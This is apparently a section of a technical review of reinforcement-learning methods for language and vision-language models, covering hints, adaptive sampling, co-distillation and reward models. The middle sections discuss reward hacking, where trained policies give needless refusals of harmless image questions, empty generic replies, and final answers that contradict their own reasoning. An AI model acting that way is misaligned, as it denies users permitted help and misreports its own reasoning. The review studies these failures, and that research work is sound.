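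A simulation by Phan and colleagues shows that a success can be worthless. In each artificial problem, the policy must get a series of decisions right. Hard problems include four decisions with 16 options each, only one of which is correct, so at the start the policy reasons its way to a full solution at most once in 65,536 attempts. The reference solutions were wrong on three of the eight types of hard decision. The table gives accuracy on new hard problems, without guidance, after three passes through the data.

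| Training | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0% |
| GRPO with the full solution always shown | 1.0% |
| GRPO with a second update on the hinted problem | 0.4% |
| RGPO, imitating every guided attempt | 12.8% |
| RGPO, imitating only verified improvements | 99.5% |

When the policy always saw the full solution, it learned to copy the answer and earned the full reward. Without the solution, it did no better than guessing among the 100 possible answers. RGPO kept an average of only 7.4 guided solutions per run, which was enough because the same decisions recur in many problems. Real mathematics problems share steps less neatly, so a gain of this size probably won't carry over to them.

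The earlier calculation changes because hinted successes are less useful to the policy than unaided ones. Suppose each of HiLL's four hints gives a success rate of 13%. The update uses one group of eight from the 32 hinted rollouts, and that group would contain about one success. Another 32 plain attempts at 1% would yield about a third of a success. Ignoring other overhead, HiLL makes better use of its rollouts only if a hinted success teaches the policy at least a third as much as an unaided one. At p = 4%, plain sampling would yield more successes, and each would be more useful.

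### More rollouts, or cheaper ones

Plain sampling also becomes more efficient if the training program stops giving every problem the same number of rollouts. Reinforce-Ada and Knapsack RL, two methods from 2025, move rollouts from problems that provide little training signal to problems near the limit of the policy's ability. Suppose the policy always solves the easy half of a batch and solves each problem in the hard half 5% of the time. With eight rollouts per problem, 34% of the hard problems produce a mixed group, with both correct and incorrect answers. Giving each easy problem two rollouts and each hard problem 14 raises that share to 51% without changing the total number of rollouts.

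Adaptive sampling needs no reference solutions, hints or second model, and every success comes from the plain problem. But as Xia and colleagues point out, it cannot create a signal when the success rate is effectively zero. If the hard problems had a success rate of 1%, the same change would raise the share of mixed groups only from 8% to 13%. A training program could therefore use adaptive sampling for problems that the policy solves occasionally and hints for those that it almost never solves.

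Another way to save compute is to have a smaller model write the rollouts. *CoDistill-GRPO* (Kwon, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion together. The small model writes 14 rollouts per problem, and both models learn from the four with the highest scores and the four with the lowest. The small model's score combines the usual reward with a bonus for text to which the large model also assigns high probability. The large model uses the usual reward, with weights that correct for training on text another model wrote.

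A training step took about 18% less time than a GRPO step on the large model, even though it updated two models. This figure excludes the six discarded rollouts. The large model averaged 53.7% on four mathematics tests, compared with 57.9% for GRPO and 42.8% before training. A short final period of ordinary GRPO raised its average to 57.3%, and the total time spent generating rollouts was still lower than for GRPO alone. The small model reached 48.8% with the same settings, compared with 47.1% when it trained alone.

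This saving is attractive for a developer who wants both models, but it is less promising for very hard problems, because small models fail more often. If a small model's rollouts use a fifth as much compute but succeed once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 100, each success takes twice as much compute.

### What the comparisons hold equal

Whether richer feedback makes better use of compute depends on what else the compute could have bought, and most experiments fix something else.

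| Comparison | Held equal | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|
| HiLL or SAGE with GRPO | Problems and training steps | Rollouts and training time |
| SAGE's hints at one fixed level with no hints | Rollouts per problem | Cost of writing hints |
| RGPO with GRPO | Responses per problem | Prompt length and extra updates |
| CoDistill-GRPO with GRPO | Rollouts used in each update | Rollouts sampled, and the size of the model that writes them |

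GRPO could run about 1,300 steps in the time HiLL takes to run 500 with Qwen2.5-7B. Those extra steps might not help much, since GRPO often levels off. Liao and colleagues' experiment on very hard problems is good evidence that hints can outperform plain sampling with the same number of rollouts and nearly equal compute. But the policy had never solved any of those problems, which is the most favourable case for hints.

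Phan and colleagues' language experiment used more ordinary problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with four plain and four guided responses per problem, the same total as for GRPO. RGPO averaged 26.8% on four mathematics tests, compared with 19.7% for GRPO. This 7.1-point gain is much larger than the one to three points typical of hints, so another group needs to confirm it. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that RGPO requires more computation than GRPO even with equal numbers of responses, because of the guided attempts and the additional imitation step.

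None of the comparisons in the table holds total compute fixed. A test that did would give every method the same number of processor hours, including those used for hints, critiques, discarded rollouts, second scorings and training any second model. Plain GRPO could use its hours for more steps or larger groups, and the test would also include adaptive sampling. It would need several compute budgets and problem sets of different difficulty, because the best method may depend on both. GRPO may well do best while mixed groups are plentiful, and hints or critiques may overtake it only once most of the remaining problems produce all-wrong groups.

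## Whether the results hold for problems with images

Most of the evidence so far comes from text-only problems. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can misread the image or reason incorrectly about it. Suppose a picture shows four cards with the numbers 2, 7, 9 and 15, and the question asks for the sum of the primes, which is 9. A model that misreads the 7 as a 1 answers 2, while one that reads every card correctly but counts 9 as a prime answers 18. Both get a reward of 0 if only the final answer is checked, although the first needs to read images more accurately and the second needs the definition of a prime.

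The check can also reward an answer that does not depend on the picture. A policy that misreads the 9 as an 8 still answers 9, and its reasoning looks correct to a judge that cannot see the cards. If the question offers four options, a policy that ignores the picture is right about a quarter of the time.

### Rewards that ignore the picture

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about an image. The model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Each model first imitated written examples, then trained with GRPO under one of three rewards:

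- The outcome-only reward looks for refusal phrases. On a risky question, a refusal earns 3 and an answer loses 3. On a harmless one, an answer earns 1.5 and a refusal loses 1.5.
- The answer-aware reward gives less weight to that decision and adds up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also adds points for naming objects on a list drawn from the image, and subtracts points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference.

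These rewards are fixed formulas, not scores learned from people's preferences, so the study tests easily computed automatic rewards rather than the overoptimisation of a reward model. The outcome-only reward also differs from the answer checks used in mathematics because it does not measure whether an answer is correct.

The reward favours refusal when the policy is unsure whether a question is risky. If the question is risky with probability p, refusing scores 4.5p − 1.5 on average and answering scores 1.5 − 4.5p, so refusing scores higher whenever p is above one third. The reward also favours short answers with no content, because all three formulas subtract 0.01 per word and add 0.1 for responses of more than five words. On a harmless question, any six-word response that isn't a refusal scores 1.54, while a careful 100-word answer scores 0.60. Under the answer-aware reward, a 100-word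 answer containing a quarter of the reference's words scores 1.1, about twice as much as a six-word answer containing none of them.

A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the oracle, the stand-in for the true reward. It took the image, the risk label and the reference answer as input, and labeled each response as a hack or not. Hacks included needless refusals and generic replies. The table gives the share of hacks on 320 test questions.

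| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, keyword check | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, and so did models trained with the answer-aware reward. The oracle also compared each response with one from the same model before reinforcement learning. Even for the largest model, it rated the earlier response better 54.9% of the time when training used the outcome-only reward. With the answer-aware reward, this fell to 26.4%, and the average score rose slightly at every model size.

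Hacking was more common when training and testing included questions on the border between harmless and risky, and the smallest model's hacking rate rose to 48.1%. The reference response to such a question is an answer with a short safety note, but the outcome-only reward gives 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether training had created the hacks or just failed to remove them. Their newly rewarded failure rate is the share of hacks among responses that earn a higher reward than the earlier model's response to the same question. In several settings it exceeded the overall hacking rate, which they take as proof that training created new failures. It shows that reward gains were concentrated on hacks, but not that training created those hacks, because the earlier model may have hacked the same questions. Suppose that 40 of 100 responses are hacks,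 and that the reward rose on 50 questions, 25 of which now have hacked responses. The newly rewarded failure rate is 50%, against 40% overall, but if the earlier model also hacked those 25 questions, training created none of those 25 failures. The direct comparisons with the earlier model are better evidence that training did damage.

### Checking the evidence with words or with a model

Adding visual evidence to the reward slightly increased hacking at every size, by about seven to eleven of the 320 questions. The keyword check gives credit for naming an object whether or not the response uses it, so a refusal that mentions a knife in the picture gets credit for the knife. Because the bonus grows with the square root of the share of objects named, naming a quarter of the list earns half the maximum bonus.

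On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judge that could see the image and decide whether the response's claims matched it. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that extra visual information helps only if the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but the experiment changed both the task and the verifier, so we can't tell which change lowered the rate. The judge was also the same model as the oracle, and a policy may learn to produce responses that a particular judge accepts without getting better at reading charts.

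A separate stress test gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and deducted a point for most other responses, whatever the picture showed. With GRPO, 48% to 53% of responses were hacks, compared with 67% to 68% with RLOO, which skips the division by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. However, this test rewarded the wrong behaviour, so an algorithm that learned nothing would have looked safest.

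### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

A model can also give a correct final answer after its reasoning leads to a different one. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes one case in which the model derived X = −11 and then gave the correct answer, 10. On multiple-choice questions, the model often reached one option in its reasoning and then chose another, or chose the option nearest to its result.

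Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct was trained on image problems using GRPO with a reward based on the final answer. Between steps 60 and 140, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted their answer rose from 6% to 19%. Accuracy improved over the whole run, but nearly all the improvement came from correct answers that contradicted the reasoning given for them.

They then added three kinds of reward for the reasoning. The first came from a process reward model that took the image as input and scored each step. The second came from gpt-oss-20b, a language model that scored each attempt separately. The third came from the same language model, which ranked all the correct attempts at a problem. The table gives averages over five tests.

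| Reward | Accuracy | Accuracy without contradictory responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Final answer | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Final answer and step marks | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Final answer and separate scores | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Final answer and ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The ranking gives each correct attempt one point for every correct attempt below it and half a point for every tie, divides the total by the number of other correct attempts, and subtracts the average score. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, and the judge puts one first, ties two in the middle and puts one last. Their scores are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Adding the usual 1 for a correct answer makes their rewards 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while the four wrong attempts get 0. GRPO's advantages are +1.79, +0.89, +0.89 and 0 for the correct attempts and −0.89 for each wrong one. The lowest-ranked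 correct attempt is neither reinforced nor discouraged in this example. A wrong attempt can never outscore a correct one.

Comparing attempts side by side also made the judge more consistent. When Jia and colleagues repeated the judging four times on the same responses, the variance of the reward was 0.016 with rankings and 0.026 with separate scores. Ranking also requires only one call to the judge per problem, instead of one per attempt.

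However, gpt-oss-20b cannot see images. When it scores attempts separately, its instructions are not to count a claim as an error if it could plausibly come from the picture. It would therefore accept the attempt that misread the 9 as an 8. The improvement shows that the reasoning agrees with the answer more often, which is useful, but it does not show that the policy reads pictures more accurately. The process reward model could see the image and still did worse, perhaps because the policy's responses had become unlike those the reward model was trained on.

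The size of the problem is also uncertain. In a second run on the same image problems, contradictions rose only from 5.0% to 8.2%. The judge that counted contradictions couldn't see the images either, so it sometimes flagged a sound response when the meaning of an option was visible only in the picture.

One run in that second experiment trained the model on GSM8K, which has school arithmetic problems and no images. Accuracy on the image tests rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, about three quarters of the gain from training on image problems, which raised it to 52.9%. Contradictions fell to 3.4%. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning on these tests may come from better reasoning or more orderly answers, with little change in how well the model perceives images.

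### Training a reward model that can see

A reward model for image tasks has to judge both the picture and the response. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained one to compare two responses to a question about an image, reason about them, and output 1 or 2 for the better one. The main reward was for matching the recorded preference. They began with Reinforce++, which compares each rollout with the whole batch instead of its own group. Training collapsed after about 150 steps, and the model produced garbled text up to the length limit.

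One cause was the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. Standard clipping does not limit this ratio when the advantage is negative and the token has become more probable. If a token's log-probability rises from −10 to −0.1, the ratio is e^9.9, or about 20,000. With an advantage of −1, that token contributes a loss of about 20,000 and outweighs the rest of the batch.

Their revised algorithm, StableReinforce, limits the difference between the log-probabilities before taking the exponential, which keeps the ratio between 0.001 and 1,000. If a token's ratio would fall outside that range, the loss no longer changes with the token's probability, so the token doesn't affect the update.

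The second cause was the standardisation of advantages. Choosing between two responses is easy to learn, so late in training almost every reward in a batch is 1. If 255 rewards are 1 and one is 0, the single failure gets an advantage of about −16. StableReinforce sets any advantage beyond 3 in either direction to zero. This has a cost, because for right-or-wrong rewards a failure's advantage passes −3 as soon as fewer than one rollout in ten fails. From then on, the filter discards every failure in the batch. (In GRPO's groups of eight, an advantage from right-or-wrong rewards can't exceed 2.65, so the filter would never act.)

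The third change deals with contradictions, which appeared here too. The model might argue that response 2 was better and then output 1. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, checks whether the reasoning supports the verdict, and the reward is

correct verdict × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × correct format,

where each term is 1 or 0. A correct and consistent response earns 2.0, a correct but contradictory one 1.5, and a wrong one at most 0.5 however consistent it is.

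Tests on VL-RewardBench, a set of paired responses to image questions, show what each part contributed. All the models in the table had 7 billion parameters and trained on the same 200,000 comparisons.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conventional reward model with a single score | 56.4% |
| Imitating GPT-4o's written comparisons | 64.8% |
| Imitation, then Reinforce++ | Collapsed |
| Imitation, then StableReinforce without the ratio limit | 67.4% |
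| Imitation, then StableReinforce without the advantage filter | 69.0% |
| Imitation, then StableReinforce | 71.9% |

More than half of the gain over the conventional reward model came from imitation, before reinforcement learning began. The best earlier model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, as of May 2025, was Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 67.2%. On a second test, Multimodal RewardBench, R1-Reward scored 82.2%, about ten points above the next-best model. On a third test, it scored 80.6%, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 82.4%. When it judged each pair 15 times and the majority verdict was used, it reached 86.5%, the highest score on that test.

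These scores measure agreement with recorded preferences on fixed pairs of responses. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy against R1-Reward, so the scores don't show how well it would hold up if a policy were trained to maximize its reward. Text-only reward models that led similar benchmarks have still given high scores to gibberish.

### Whether hints supply sight or reasoning

The hints in *ADHint* are the openings of reasoning traces written by larger vision-language models. The policy first makes eight attempts at a problem without help, then eight more with a hint. The length of the hint depends on how many of the first eight attempts failed. If all failed, the hint is about 20% of the trace, and if half failed, it is about 10%.

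To keep hinted successes from dominating the update, ADHint rescales the advantages of plain and hinted attempts separately. For each kind, it divides the average reward of all 16 attempts by the average reward of that kind. It then multiplies the advantage of each success by this ratio and divides the advantage of each failure by it. If one plain attempt and five hinted ones succeed, the plain success's advantage triples from +1.29 to +3.87, while each hinted success's advantage falls to +0.77. If every plain attempt fails, the advantages of the plain attempts become zero and the policy learns only from the hinted ones.

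The policy also learns to write the opening itself, with two restrictions. Opening tokens count less if the policy is much more or much less uncertain about them than about its own continuation. A failed attempt does not make its opening less probable. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy without hints on six tests.

| Version | Single most likely answer | Average of eight sampled answers |
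|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no hints | 56.5% | 57.2% |
| ADHint | 58.6% | 59.2% |
| Hints shortened over time, not by difficulty | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| Ordinary advantages | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| No weighting of opening tokens by uncertainty | 57.0% | 55.9% |
| Failures also count against the opening | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Hints of up to 40% of the trace | 58.0% | 56.8% |
| Hints of up to 60% of the trace | 56.2% | 57.2% |

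The two-point gain is typical of hints for text problems, and it disappeared when the hints were long. Across five other vision-language models, the gain in sampled answers ranged from 0.8 to 3.0 points. ADHint and GRPO both used 16 rollouts per problem, but ADHint took 8.6 hours and GRPO took 6.9, not counting the time needed to write the traces.

Not every hint method carried over to images. In the same experiments, GHPO, which beat GRPO on text problems, scored only 51.8% for a single answer. ADHint had to reimplement GHPO, and the traces for the image problems averaged 3,100 tokens, much longer than the solutions GHPO was designed for. Its low score may therefore be due more to the long hints than to the images.

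One training example shows why it is hard to tell what the policy learns from these hints. The task is to find a side, z, of a right triangle in a diagram, where the longest side is divided into lengths of 4 and 6. Without a hint, the policy chose 2√10. With a hint that described the diagram and worked out that the longest side is 10, it reached the correct answer, 2√15. The hint supplied both a reading of the picture and the first step of the reasoning. Separating the two would require comparing hints that only describe the picture with hints that only suggest a method, and *ADHint* does not include this comparison.

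*Beacon*'s hints mainly describe what to do. Its policy can write short programs to crop, enlarge or rotate an image, then look at the result. When eight attempts all fail, Gemini 3.1 Pro tries to solve the problem with such programs. If its answer is correct, Gemini turns the solution into a list of steps and their purposes, leaving out the answer. For a distant road sign, a hint might be "crop the sign, enlarge it and read the number". The policy then knows where to look but still has to read the number itself.

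For the update, Beacon removes the hint from the prompt and corrects for the change in the same way as Guide. Its reward also discourages unnecessary programs. If any attempt in the group succeeds without a program, a correct attempt that used one earns 0.25 instead of 1.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Average accuracy on 13 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 52.9% |
| Imitating worked examples | 56.9% |
| Imitation and GRPO | 57.1% |
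| With hints | 57.6% |
| With the reward against needless programs | 57.8% |
| With both | 59.0% |

Imitation provided four of the six points gained. Hints added half a point to GRPO alone and 1.2 points when the new reward was already in place. In the second case, hints raised accuracy on five of the tests by 0.3 points when the policy could run programs and lowered it by 0.7 points when it could not. The policy seems to have learned from the hints to use its tools better, but there is no sign that it interpreted images or reasoned better without the tools.

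*C2F-Thinker* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a hint that is part of the answer. The policy receives a video clip with sound and a transcript, and rates the speaker's feeling on a scale such as −3 to +3. It first states whether the feeling is positive, neutral or negative, then explains its reasoning and gives a score. When all attempts at a clip fail, the training program writes the correct category at the start of the response and the policy continues from there. The hint corrects the policy's perceptual judgement but does not point to the tone of voice or facial expression that should have led the policy to the correct category.

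The hint may not train that judgement directly either. If the new attempts form their own group, they all begin with the same category and their advantages sum to zero, so the updates to those first tokens cancel. The policy then learns to explain and score a feeling it has been given, and any improvement in recognising feelings would have to be indirect.

After training on one English dataset, the model correctly classified 88.7% of clips from that dataset as positive or negative, while the same base model trained to give scores without reasoning reached 90.5%. The reasoning model did better than the other on data from other sources, with 83.8% against 81.0% on one Chinese dataset and 82.7% against 75.8% on another. Luo and colleagues attribute this to reasoning that transfers between datasets. The comparison covers their whole method, which also includes imitating a larger model's explanations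 and a separate reward for the category, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the hints.
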